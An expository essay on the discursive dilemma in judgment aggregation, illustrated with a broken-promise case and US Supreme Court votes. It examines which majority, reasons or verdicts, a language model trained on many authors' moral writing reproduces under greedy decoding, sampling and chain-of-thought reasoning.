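# The discursive dilemma in language models: majority verdicts, majority reasons and the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning

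## What is the discursive dilemma, and how does it arise for a language model?

The discursive dilemma arises when every member of a group holds consistent views on some logically connected questions, but the majority views on those questions contradict one another. Lawyers noticed it in courts with several judges, and philosophers and economists then built a general theory around it. The standard examples are still panels and committees, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also raise the problem. They learn from the writing of many people who disagree about right and wrong, and a user who asks one a moral question usually wants a single answer.

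Suppose a woman told a friend that she would help him move house, and on the day she stayed at home. Three judgments about her matter here:

- p: she made a binding promise.
- q: she had no adequate excuse for breaking it.
- r: she acted wrongly.

Suppose also that everyone agrees that she acted wrongly exactly when p and q are both true. The judgments p and q are then premises, meaning judgments that serve as reasons for a verdict, and r is the verdict. Three people consider the case.

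| | p: binding promise? | q: no adequate excuse? | r: acted wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

Ben thinks she promised but had a good excuse. Cara thinks a casual "sure, I'll be there" isn't a binding promise, but that the excuse would have been a poor one if it were. Nobody in the table has made a logical mistake. Yet the majority views in the bottom row are that she made a binding promise, had no excuse for breaking it, and did nothing wrong. This happens because the two majorities consist of different people. Ann and Ben accept p, and Ann and Cara accept q, but only Ann accepts both, so only Ann condemns her.

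There are two obvious ways to combine these three people's judgments into a single verdict. Premise-based aggregation takes the majority view on each premise and derives the verdict from those views, which here gives "she acted wrongly". Verdict-based aggregation takes the majority view on the verdict and ignores the premises, which gives "she did not act wrongly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls the verdict-based procedure "conclusion-based" and also gives the older legal names, issue-by-issue for voting on the premises and case-by-case for voting on the outcome.

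### From appeal courts to groups in general

American appeal courts usually sit in panels, but legal theory long treated judging as the work of one person. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) set out to correct this in *Unpacking the Court*, and began by separating two things a group might be combining, preferences and judgments. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, they have expressed preferences, and neither is wrong. If one thinks meat is the healthier food and the other thinks fish is, they have made judgments. At least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement gives both a reason to think again. Kornhauser and Sager held that judges make judgments. They also considered the objection that moral judgments are ultimately preferences. They replied that even someone who accepts this still has to reason from starting values to conclusions, and that a claim of the form "given this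 value, that follows" can be right or wrong for everybody. The promise case depends only on claims of this kind.

The 1986 article then considered whether a panel of sensible judges makes a sensible court. If each judge decides like cases alike, the court will too, so it will be consistent. But its decisions may not be coherent, in the sense of flowing from one unified set of principles, even if each judge's decisions are. In one of the article's examples, three judges with different theories of free speech vote on three laws. The court allows a ban on misleading advertisements but strikes down bans on leaflets and corporate campaigning, a combination that none of the three judges supports.

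The table with premises and a verdict came later. Kornhauser introduced the name "doctrinal paradox" in a solo article in 1992, and Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, made the problem their main subject. An appeal court can add up its judges' votes on the outcome, or add up their votes on each issue and combine the results, and the two methods can give different answers. The standard example is a breach of contract case in which a defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds both, one finds a contract but no breach, and one finds a breach but no valid contract. The defendant is liable if the court counts votes on the issues, but not if it counts votes on the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager thought neither method was always better, and proposed a "metavote", in which the judges openly discuss and then vote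 on which method should control the case.

The dilemma also arises in real courts. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, describes the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*, where the defendant was entitled to have his trial revised if his confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. Porello gives the votes of three of the nine justices, and they follow the same pattern as those of Ann, Ben and Cara.

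The step from courts to groups of every kind is mainly due to the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, preferred "discursive" to "doctrinal" because the problem needs no legal doctrine, only a group that makes judgments on the basis of reasons. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because nothing strictly paradoxical happens: the group faces a choice in which each option has a cost. His example is a firm whose employees own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the protection effective. If each of them goes away and casts a ballot on the pay rise, the firm follows the verdicts. If a chairperson takes a show of hands on the danger, then another on the protection, and lets logic do the rest, the firm follows the premises. Both are perfectly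 ordinary ways to run a meeting, and most people who run meetings have probably never noticed that they can lead to different decisions. (Pettit himself argues that groups should reason from their premises where they can.)

Each premise can win a majority even when everyone rejects the conclusion. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) add a third premise to the workplace case, that the employees can bear the loss of pay, and have each of three workers reject a different premise. Each premise then wins two to one, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice. A chairperson who followed the majority vote on each premise would therefore commit the firm to a sacrifice that no worker supports.

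Pettit also describes a version in which any one of several reasons is enough for the conclusion. The promise case takes this form when the group considers her possible defences, because she is in the clear if there was no binding promise or if she had an adequate excuse. The group rejects each defence by two to one, and then clears her by two to one. The members' judgements are the same as before, but this version makes the objection to each procedure easier to appreciate. Critics can object to acquitting her because neither defence convinced a majority, or to condemning her because most of the group accepted at least one defence.

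### Why no voting rule removes the problem

The dilemma also affects voting rules other than simple majority. List and Pettit proved that no rule meeting three conditions can always give the group a set of judgments that is complete and consistent and includes whatever follows from it. First, the rule must work for any combination of individual views, provided each person's own views meet that same standard (universal domain). Second, it must give everyone equal weight, so that swapping two people's views changes nothing (anonymity). Third, the group's view on each question must depend only on who accepts it, in the same way for every question (systematicity).

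List and Pettit give the formal proof in an appendix, but the promise table is enough to show the result for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters can matter. In the table, p, q and "not r" each have two supporters, so the rule must accept all of them or reject all of them. Accepting all of them is the contradiction in the bottom row. If the group rejects all of them, completeness forces it to accept "not p", "not q" and r, which is also a contradiction. The same problem arises in any larger group with an odd number of people, which can be built by adding pairs in which one person accepts p, q and r and the other rejects them all. Each pair adds one supporter to each of p, q and "not r", so their support remains equal. In a group with an even number of people, if half accept all three propositions and half reject them all, r and "not r"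 have equal support, so the rule must contradict itself by accepting both or violate completeness by accepting neither.

Every way out of the dilemma gives something up, and List and Pettit go through the options. Premise-based aggregation gives up systematicity, because members vote on only some questions and the other answers are deduced from the results. A group can also give up anonymity and let one person decide. It can give up completeness and endorse only what a large enough supermajority accepts. With three questions, the supermajority must be more than two thirds, which in the promise case leaves the group with no opinion about anything. Finally, majority voting avoids the dilemma in an odd-sized group if its members happen to fit in a line from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The group then adopts the views of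 the person in the middle, but Ann, Ben and Cara can't be ordered this way.

The theorem's significance depends on how reasonable one finds systematicity, which List and Pettit call the more controversial condition. Mongin (2012) goes further in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*. He thinks systematicity has no moral standing and that its only defence is technical convenience. Later theorems that he reviews get similar results from weaker conditions, so the general difficulty doesn't depend on systematicity.

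Mongin points out that the literature conflates two problems. The doctrinal paradox is a disagreement between two methods, and it makes sense only once someone has specified which judgments are premises and which is the verdict. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within one set of majority judgments. List and Pettit formulate it by adding the linking rule, "she acted wrongly if and only if p and q", as a fourth proposition to vote on. Everyone accepts the rule, so the group has now accepted four statements that cannot all be true, and this contradiction arises without labelling any of them a premise. Mongin grants that treating the rule as a proposition made the mathematics possible, but he doubts that a court's doctrine is just another proposition for judges to vote on, since it might be closer to a rule or a command.

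His doubt matters more for morals than for contracts. In the promise case, we stipulate that everyone accepts the linking rule, but real people may not. Some would say that breaking a trivial promise without an excuse is rude at worst, and they could consistently accept p and q and reject r. A survey that finds majorities for p and q but against r may reflect either the dilemma or people who hold a different rule. The totals alone can't distinguish the two, so one has to look at how each respondent's answers fit together.

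There is an older relative of all this. In the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each voter's own ranking is in order. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that both belong to one family and says exactly when majority voting on separate yes-or-no questions is safe. It is safe if the constraints that link the questions can all be written as statements of the form "this or that", with at most two parts each (either part may be a denial). The rule in the promise case breaks up into three such statements:

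- not r, or p (if she acted wrongly, she made a binding promise);
- not r, or q (if she acted wrongly, she had no adequate excuse);
- not p, or not q, or r (if she made the promise and had no excuse, she acted wrongly).

Majority voting can violate only the last of these. Everyone who accepts r also accepts p and q, so whenever a majority accepts r, a majority also accepts each premise. In a case like this one, majority reasons can therefore imply guilt when the majority verdict is not guilty, but the reverse cannot happen. The opposite holds in a case where any one of several wrongs is enough for guilt.

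### Where a language model comes in

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous body of text by many authors. At each point in the text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model to give that token a slightly higher probability. When authors continue the same kind of passage in different ways, the model learns to spread its probability over those continuations. The training text includes pooled moral text, in which many authors state moral verdicts, reasons or both, such as advice columns, forum arguments, sermons and court opinions. Some of these authors explain their verdicts, but many only say that somebody behaved badly.

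A language model's probabilities can be turned into an answer in more than one way. Suppose a model is asked whether the woman acted wrongly, and it gives "no" a probability of two thirds and "yes" one third. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable continuation, it answers "no" every time. Under sampling, which draws each continuation at random according to the probabilities, it answers "yes" in about one run out of three. Greedy decoding behaves a bit like a majority vote, and sampling a bit like asking a random member of the crowd. Commercial chatbots often use settings in between.

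What the model writes before the verdict also matters. A direct answer is a verdict that the model gives without first writing any reasoning. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own, so the answer then depends on that reasoning too. In the promise case, suppose the model has just written that she made a binding promise and had no adequate excuse. The natural continuation is that she acted wrongly, because everyone in the table who accepts both premises says so. A model that answers directly has no such reasoning to continue from. Whether actual models behave this way is an empirical question, but there is reason to suspect that the two ways of asking could favour different majorities.

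Nearly every model that the public uses has also been through post-training, in which developers train it further on example conversations, people's ratings of its answers, written principles, or rewards for solving problems correctly. This can move its moral answers far from the shares of opinion in the original text. In terms of List and Pettit's theorem, post-training is roughly a departure from anonymity, since a few thousand raters or the drafters of a document may count for more than millions of authors. So when a chatbot sides with one majority or the other, it may be a majority of the raters or drafters rather than of the people who wrote the original text.

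None of these stages includes a vote. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) makes a similar point about giving a model a set of people's opinions and asking for a statement they could all accept. It objects that the model applies no explicit aggregation rule, unlike the voting rules of social choice theory, which anyone can write down and check, and that its result is opaque and probably not reproducible. A critic can at least count the opinions in that prompt, but in training the opinions are scattered over the whole corpus, and for most authors there is no record of a full set of judgments on p, q and r.

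The question of which procedure a model "follows" can therefore only be about its answers. When a population's majorities accept p and q but reject r, a model that says the woman acted wrongly matches premise-based aggregation, and one that says she did not matches verdict-based aggregation. Cases where the two procedures agree can't show which one a model matches, however many of them a benchmark contains. A match also doesn't show how the model reached its answer, since a model that post-training had made strict about promises would say "wrong" whatever the population thought. A model can also do what a rational group cannot do under List and Pettit's theorem. Asked about p, q and r in three separate conversations, it can answer yes, yes and no, exactly reproducing the contradictory bottom row. The open questions are which majority a model's verdict matches when the two procedures disagree,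 and whether the match changes when the model reasons before it answers.

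## How often would majority reasons and majority verdicts conflict?

Anyone who accepts the linking rule in the promise case holds one of four combinations of judgments. They accept both premises and condemn the woman, or they accept only p, only q or neither, and clear her. A profile gives the share of the population that holds each combination. Majority reasons and majority verdict conflict exactly when:

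- more than half accept p;
- more than half accept q;
- fewer than half accept both.

The level of support for each premise doesn't determine whether the majority's reasons and verdict conflict. If 60% accept p and 60% accept q, the share who accept both could be anything from 20% to 60%. If people who accept p are just as likely as others to accept q, the share is 36% and the majority clears her. To avoid a conflict, more than five in six of the people who accept p would have to accept q.

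Larger majorities leave less room for conflict. If 80% accept each of two premises, at most 40% can reject at least one, so at least 60% accept both. But moral verdicts often depend on more than two premises. Someone might condemn the woman only if she made a binding promise, her friend hadn't released her from it, he still needed the help, and she had no adequate excuse. The table gives the share of people who accept every premise, assuming that accepting one premise is independent of accepting the others.

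| Share accepting each premise | Two premises | Three premises | Four premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

Every figure below 50% is a conflict between majority reasons and the majority verdict. With 80% support for each premise, the conflict first appears with four premises, and with 90% support it first appears with seven. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people accept or reject each premise independently of the others. With four premises at 80% support, the share who condemn her could range from 20%, if a different fifth of the population rejects each premise, to 80%, if the same people accept all four.

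### The chance of conflict in a group

In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated how likely a group is to have such a profile. In his model, the probabilities of the four combinations are the same for every member, and members form their judgments independently. Suppose first that all four combinations are equally likely. With three people, the majority reasons and majority verdict then conflict only if one person accepts both premises, one accepts only p and one accepts only q, as Ann, Ben and Cara do. This happens in six of the 64 possible assignments, or about 9%. The chance rises to 22% with 11 people and 25% with 51.

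List infers the limit of one quarter from his calculations without proving it, but a short argument confirms it. When the four combinations are equally likely, each member in effect tosses one fair coin for p and another for q. In an odd-sized group, p and q each win a majority half the time, independently, so both win a quarter of the time. These cases are all conflicts unless the same majority accepts both premises. On average only a quarter of members accept both, so this exception becomes vanishingly rare as the group grows. With three premises, the same argument gives a limit of one eighth. Extra premises therefore make conflict rarer when people are evenly split on each one, because every premise needs its own majority, but more likely when each premise already has a majority.

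An exactly even split is a very special case, as List's figures for other profiles show.

| Accept both / only p / only q / neither | 3 people | 11 people | 101 people | 1,501 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 61% |
| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 21% | 24% | 17% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 62% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
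| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 30% | 16% | 0.01% |

List proves that the chance of conflict goes to 100% as the group grows if the underlying probabilities satisfy the three conditions above, and to zero if they clearly violate one of them. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the actual shares in a big enough group come close to the probabilities. Among the millions of authors behind a language model's training text, conflict would therefore depend almost entirely on the profile and very little on chance.

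If every possible division of a large population into the four combinations counts equally, exactly one in eight produces a conflict. By symmetry, p and q both have majorities in a quarter of these divisions, and in half of that quarter there is a conflict because no majority accepts both together. This figure only describes the possible divisions, and there is no reason to think that real moral questions are spread evenly over them.

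List also considers premises that have correct answers, using the setting of Condorcet's jury theorem, in which each person is somewhat more likely than not to be right. Suppose that the woman really did make a binding promise and had no adequate excuse. If each person has between a 50% and a 71% chance of being right about each premise, independently, a large group is almost certain to have a conflict. A majority accepts each premise, but fewer than half of the members accept both. If each person's chance is above 71%, the conflict disappears. It also disappears if either premise is false, because a large group then rejects that premise. The 71% limit is the square root of one half, and it rises towards 100% with more premises.

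List shows that a slight tendency to prefer the right option makes the cycles in Condorcet's voting paradox vanish in large groups, whereas a slight tendency to judge each premise correctly can make the discursive dilemma almost certain. He stresses that his results on competence depend heavily on each person's judgments on p and q being independent. If people who are right about one premise are always right about the other, majority reasons and majority verdicts never conflict.

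### When people's leanings cluster

List's model gives every member the same probabilities, but people who write about morals belong to congregations, professions and online forums with their own habits of judgment. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, allow for such differences. In their model, each person has a leaning, which is a set of probabilities over the four combinations. An imaginary adversary assigns each person a leaning from a fixed collection to make conflict as likely or as unlikely as possible, so the leanings can be correlated in any way. Given these leanings, each person's combination must be independent of everyone else's, and every leaning must give each combination at least a small chance.

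Liu and Xia prove that the outcome depends on the averages that the adversary can produce by mixing leanings from the menu. For a rule like the one in the promise case, and groups of three or more, their theorem has the following consequences:

- If no such average meets the three conditions for conflict or lies on their border, the chance of conflict shrinks exponentially as the group grows, whatever the adversary does.
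- If some average does, the adversary can keep the chance above a fixed positive level, however large the group.
- If every average does, the chance stays above a fixed level even when the adversary tries to prevent conflict.

In a further case of the theorem, which arises only when the verdict depends on a single premise, the chance falls more slowly, with the square root of the group's size. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, each person has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both premises, and conflict soon vanishes. In another, some people are equally likely to hold any of the four combinations and others almost never reject both premises, and conflict persists however these leanings are assigned. Liu and Xia confirmed the pattern by simulating a million groups for each assignment.

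Under the theorem, pooling two communities can create a conflict even if neither has one on its own. Suppose one forum treats casual assurances as promises but accepts excuses readily, while another is less ready to count such assurances as promises but is stricter about excuses.

| | Accept both | Only p | Only q | Neither | Total for p | Total for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A | 30% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 35% |
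| Forum B | 30% | 5% | 60% | 5% | 35% | 90% |
| Equal mix | 30% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

In each forum, a majority rejects one premise and 70% clear her, so reasons and verdict agree. In the mixture, both premises win comfortably but 70% still clear her, so reasons and verdict conflict. A training corpus also mixes communities, so studies of single communities could miss conflicts in the pooled text. The theorem assumes independent noise, but online authors who repeat one another's judgments don't have it, and a single popular post could shift many of them at once.

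### Conflicts in the US Supreme Court

Most of the recorded cases come from courts, because judges publish their reasons. In *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010), David Cohen reported that earlier scholars had found roughly twenty conflicts in the history of the US Supreme Court. He added eleven that they had overlooked or misclassified.

One of the older examples is *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which a former coal company challenged a law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. As Cohen counts the votes, four justices thought the law took the company's property unconstitutionally, one thought it violated due process, and four thought it did neither. The Court therefore struck the law down by five to four. Either ground would have been enough to do so, but a majority rejected each one, the property ground by five to four and the due process ground by eight to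 one. The majority reasons thus supported upholding the law, contrary to the majority verdict.

Cohen's own eleven cases concern precedent. Whether to follow an earlier decision depends on two premises, though it may seem like a single question. The earlier decision must be good law, and it must apply to the present case. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), the Court had to decide whether taxpayers could sue over spending by the executive branch that they thought unlawfully supported religion. An earlier case, *Flast*, had let taxpayers challenge spending that Congress authorised. Four justices thought *Flast* was good law and covered the new case, three thought it was good law but didn't cover it, and two thought it covered the case but was bad law. A majority therefore accepted each premise, by seven to two that *Flast* was good law and by six to three that it covered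 the case, but the taxpayers lost by five to four.

Friedman and Weymark (2021), in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, show that this is a case of the doctrinal paradox with particular premises. They still think it deserves separate attention because it can arise in cases that appear to have only one issue. They also looked for later examples in the Court's decisions between 2010 and 2018. Nineteen of these lacked a majority opinion, and only one of the nineteen, *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland*, plausibly had a conflict over precedent.

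Even that case is uncertain. Justice Scalia wrote that the relevant precedent was bad law, which was enough to decide his vote, and never said whether it would otherwise have applied. His answer would have determined the majority view on that premise. Friedman and Weymark infer from his other writings that he would have said yes, and they acknowledge that there is no conflict if they are wrong.

The known cases don't give a rate for the Court or for any other group. The justices choose most of their cases and tend to get hard ones, which should produce more disagreement than usual. But some conflicts never appear in the record because judges often don't address every premise. A judge who rejects one necessary premise has no need to discuss the others. Friedman and Weymark also report that the legal scholars David Post and Steven Salop suggest judges may withhold their views strategically,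 because stating them could expose the conflict and lead colleagues to change their votes.

### When people fall into a line

Majority reasons and majority verdicts can't conflict in a population that fits the left-to-right line List and Pettit describe. For each question, everyone on one side of a dividing point answers yes and everyone on the other side answers no, though the dividing point can differ between questions. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) calls this condition "unidimensional alignment". Here is an example with five people, from the most lenient to the strictest.

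| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: binding promise? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| q: no adequate excuse? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| r: acted wrongly? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are the same as person 3's, because the larger side on each question always includes the person in the middle of the line. With an even number of people, the majority accepts whatever the middle two both accept. Ann, Ben and Cara can't form such a line. Cara alone rejects p, Ben alone rejects q, and Ann alone accepts r, so all three would have to be at an end.

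List suggests that alignment could arise when people agree on what their disagreement is about, for instance when each person's position between liberal and conservative determines their answer to every question. A general tendency to be strict or lenient could produce alignment in the promise case. But people's views on what counts as a promise may be largely unrelated to their views on what counts as an excuse, in which case no single ordering of people would fit their answers to both questions.

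List notes that alignment is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding the conflict. With two premises, alignment fails as soon as a population contains one person who accepts both premises, one who accepts only p and one who accepts only q. Any large population will surely contain all three, so exact alignment is unrealistic. Near-alignment still helps a lot. If only 5% of people accept q alone, a conflict requires the share who accept both premises to fall between 45% and 50%.

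### From tables to moral writing

All these results are based on people's complete judgments, which moral writing seldom contains. If moral authors are like judges, many will give only one reason. The omissions wouldn't be random, because someone who clears the woman needs to reject only one premise, while someone who condemns her must accept both.

This can hide a conflict. Take the equal mix of the two forums, and suppose that everyone who condemns her states both premises, while everyone who clears her mentions only one premise that they reject. Then 30% of authors write that she made a binding promise (p). The 32.5% who accept only q write that she didn't, as do half of the 5% who reject both premises, which makes 35%. A reader who counts the written reasons finds a majority against p, although 62.5% of the authors accept it. The same happens with q, so the written reasons now agree with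 the verdict. Other profiles don't hide the conflict. If 40% accept both premises and 30% accept each one alone, the written reasons favour both premises by 40 to 30. Authors who condemn her may also leave out premises, especially those they think are obvious.

Authors also disagree about which premises matter. Friedman and Weymark point out that the legal paradoxes assume the judges agree on which issues are relevant, and that identifying those issues can be contentious even in court. Moral arguments have no doctrine to settle this. One author may care only about whether the friend was left stranded, and another about whether she apologised. People who reject p but condemn her for letting a friend down add to the votes against her, which can remove a conflict. But people who reject the linking rule, such as those who think breaking a trivial promise is merely rude, can widen the gap between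 reasons and verdict.

How often the dilemma occurs in moral opinion is therefore an open empirical question. Liu and Xia observe that a lack of datasets has limited empirical studies of judgment aggregation, since many classic settings, such as courts, are infrequent, high-stakes and private. Moral verdicts are much easier to find, for instance in Reddit threads where users judge one another's conduct, but a comment with a verdict needn't contain a view on every premise. A suitable survey would ask the same people about each premise, the verdict and the linking rule. List's figures indicate how large it would have to be, since a random sample behaves like a group in his model. If 55% of the population accept both premises, 20% accept only the first and 20% only the second, a sample of 501 people shows a conflict that doesn't exist in the population about 1% of the time. If only 51% accept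 both, this happens about a third of the time.

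## What does training on many people's moral writing lead a model to reproduce?

The scoring rule in next-token training determines what a language model comes to reproduce. At each point in the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take passages about the promise case that end with "Did she act wrongly?", and suppose that a third of them continue with "yes" and two thirds with "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of y, its average penalty is:

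−(1/3) log y − (2/3) log(1 − y)

The average penalty is smallest when y is exactly one third, where it is 0.92 with base-2 logarithms. A model that gives both answers equal probability gets 1.00, and one that gives "yes" only 1% gets 2.22, because its penalty is large every time an author says "yes". The best strategy is therefore frequency matching, which means giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training text.

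For whole texts by many authors, an ideal predictor's probabilities follow a mixture formula:

P(text) = sum over authors of (author's weight) × P(text | author)

The last term is the probability that a given author would write that text. The weight is the author's share of the training text, whereas a vote would count everyone equally. Someone who posts a thousand comments about broken promises counts a thousand times as much as someone who posts one, and people who never write about the subject don't count at all. Developers also change the weights when they filter out pages or remove duplicates. Most people may therefore disagree with the view that most of the training text expresses.

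### Drawing an author or taking a vote

A model that matches the frequencies of answers in its training data and samples from them answers like an author drawn at random from that data. It reliably gives the majority's answer only if something selects the most probable answer, such as greedy decoding, a tally of many sampled answers, or post-training.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for experts who all answer the same questions and have equal weight. The predictor with the lowest penalty is the average of the experts, so answers sampled from it can't be better on average than those of the best expert. This changes when the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, is close to zero. The model then nearly always gives its most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

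Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models to predict moves in online chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at around 1500, but only at low temperatures. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues link such failures to less diverse data. Voting helps in chess because different players make different blunders, but on a moral question with no agreed answer, it only determines whose answer the model gives.

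Greedy decoding also selects the most common wording, which may not express the most common opinion. Suppose 60% of authors clear the woman, split evenly between "She did nothing wrong", "It was fine" and "No, not really", while the other 40% all write "That was wrong". Each answer clearing her has a probability of only 20%, so greedy decoding produces "That was wrong", against the majority verdict. Asking for a plain "yes" or "no" avoids this problem.

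### An experiment with contradictory mathematics

Real models are not ideal predictors, so they may not match the frequencies in their training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on mathematical problems. He trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on 5,000 problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

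Krestnikov's main measure is the aggregate share:

P(correct solution) ÷ [P(correct solution) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for the problem, an average of 12 for random errors. Half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many errors are possible. The last column gives a more common measure, the share of problems on which the model rates the correct solution above the one random error in the corpus.

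| Parameters | Aggregate share, random errors | Aggregate share, one false rule | Pairs won, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

When the errors in the training data were random, the largest of these models assigned the correct solution a probability nine percentage points above its frequency in the data. With a separate corpus and a different error generator, the probability was almost the same, at 59.4%. The smaller models' low probabilities for correct solutions don't show a preference for errors, because small models also assign some probability to strings that never occurred in the data. When Krestnikov trained the smallest size on a related error-free corpus, it still assigned the correct solutions a probability of only 64.1%.

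Correct solutions had no advantage over solutions that followed a single false rule, at any model size. Their share fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, their share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution's share against that rule was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov doesn't know why.

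The pairwise scores make the preference for truth look much stronger than it is. Suppose there are ten possible errors and the model can't tell which one will appear. A model that matches frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each error 5%, so the correct solution wins every pairwise comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov estimates that pairwise measures overstate the advantage three- to fourfold at 86 million parameters. When he replaced one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, the share of pairs won jumped from 47% to 79%, but the aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. He withdrew the claims in an earlier version of the work that depended on the jump.

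Larger models gave similar results. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the aggregate share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against one false rule. These models are small by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

He also varied the proportions of correct and wrong solutions, which bears more directly on majorities. With two random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 33.3%, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 44.9%. With four errors, the figures were 20% and 36.1%. Wrong solutions together kept most of the probability, but it was split among them, so a correct solution could still be the most probable single answer.

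Models favored the majority's false solutions much more often when those solutions all followed one rule. The smallest model rated the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would do so in every pair. Greedy decoding can therefore go against a majority whose members all give different answers, but it will tend to follow a majority whose members agree.

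### From mathematics to morals

Moral disagreement probably resembles the false rule more than the random errors, because people are usually predictable in how strict they are about promises or how lenient they are about excuses. If the results carry over, next-token training will preserve both strict and lenient outlooks roughly in proportion to their shares of the text. The effect doesn't seem to be limited to mathematical text. Krestnikov also trained models on an equal mix of Wikipedia paragraphs and copies in which he had consistently swapped names, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models rated the true paragraph above the altered one in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

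But the experiments don't show how a model treats majority reasons and majority verdicts when they conflict. The two versions of a problem differ in a single derivation, and each contains both its working and its answer. No population in the corpus accepts two premises while rejecting the conclusion that follows from them. Mathematics also has right answers, so the nine-point advantage over random errors has no obvious moral counterpart. At most, it suggests that a position whose verdicts follow predictably from the facts of a case might have a slight advantage over one whose verdicts look arbitrary. In the promise case, the majority who clear the woman do so for different reasons, which could matter if the model writes its reasons first.

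### Models as mixtures of authors

A model trained on contradictory text can still write a consistent paragraph, because most paragraphs in its training text have one author. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single, unidentified author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31% were consistent with the beliefs of the first type of author, 33% with those of the second, and 36% only with those of the third.

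The network had also learned to distinguish the types of author. After five propositions, a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for the first type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. He concluded that such a model can only model the beliefs of whichever author the context suggests, and that one shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition.

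In the mixture formula, the context changes the authors' weights. If a text about the promise case has already said that there was no binding promise, then only Cara of the three could have written it, and her verdict becomes certain. The prompt also changes the weights, because a question phrased like a sermon shifts weight towards people who write sermons, and one phrased like a Reddit post shifts it towards Reddit users. So the majority that greedy decoding follows can change with the phrasing of the question, even if every author's views stay the same.

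*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from single authors to groups with shared features, called personas. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. They propose that the model had already learned to distinguish truthful from untruthful kinds of author, and that fine-tuning mainly changed which kind it imitated.

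They then built an artificial corpus to test when this is possible. Imaginary agents wrote equations using operators that each had a true and a false meaning. If some agents were truthful about all the operators and others about none, the model correctly predicted whether a new agent would be truthful about an operator it had never seen that agent use. If each agent was truthful about a different selection of operators, the model no longer predicted this correctly. It even expected false equations from the most truthful new agent, because the training agent most similar to it had been wrong about that operator.

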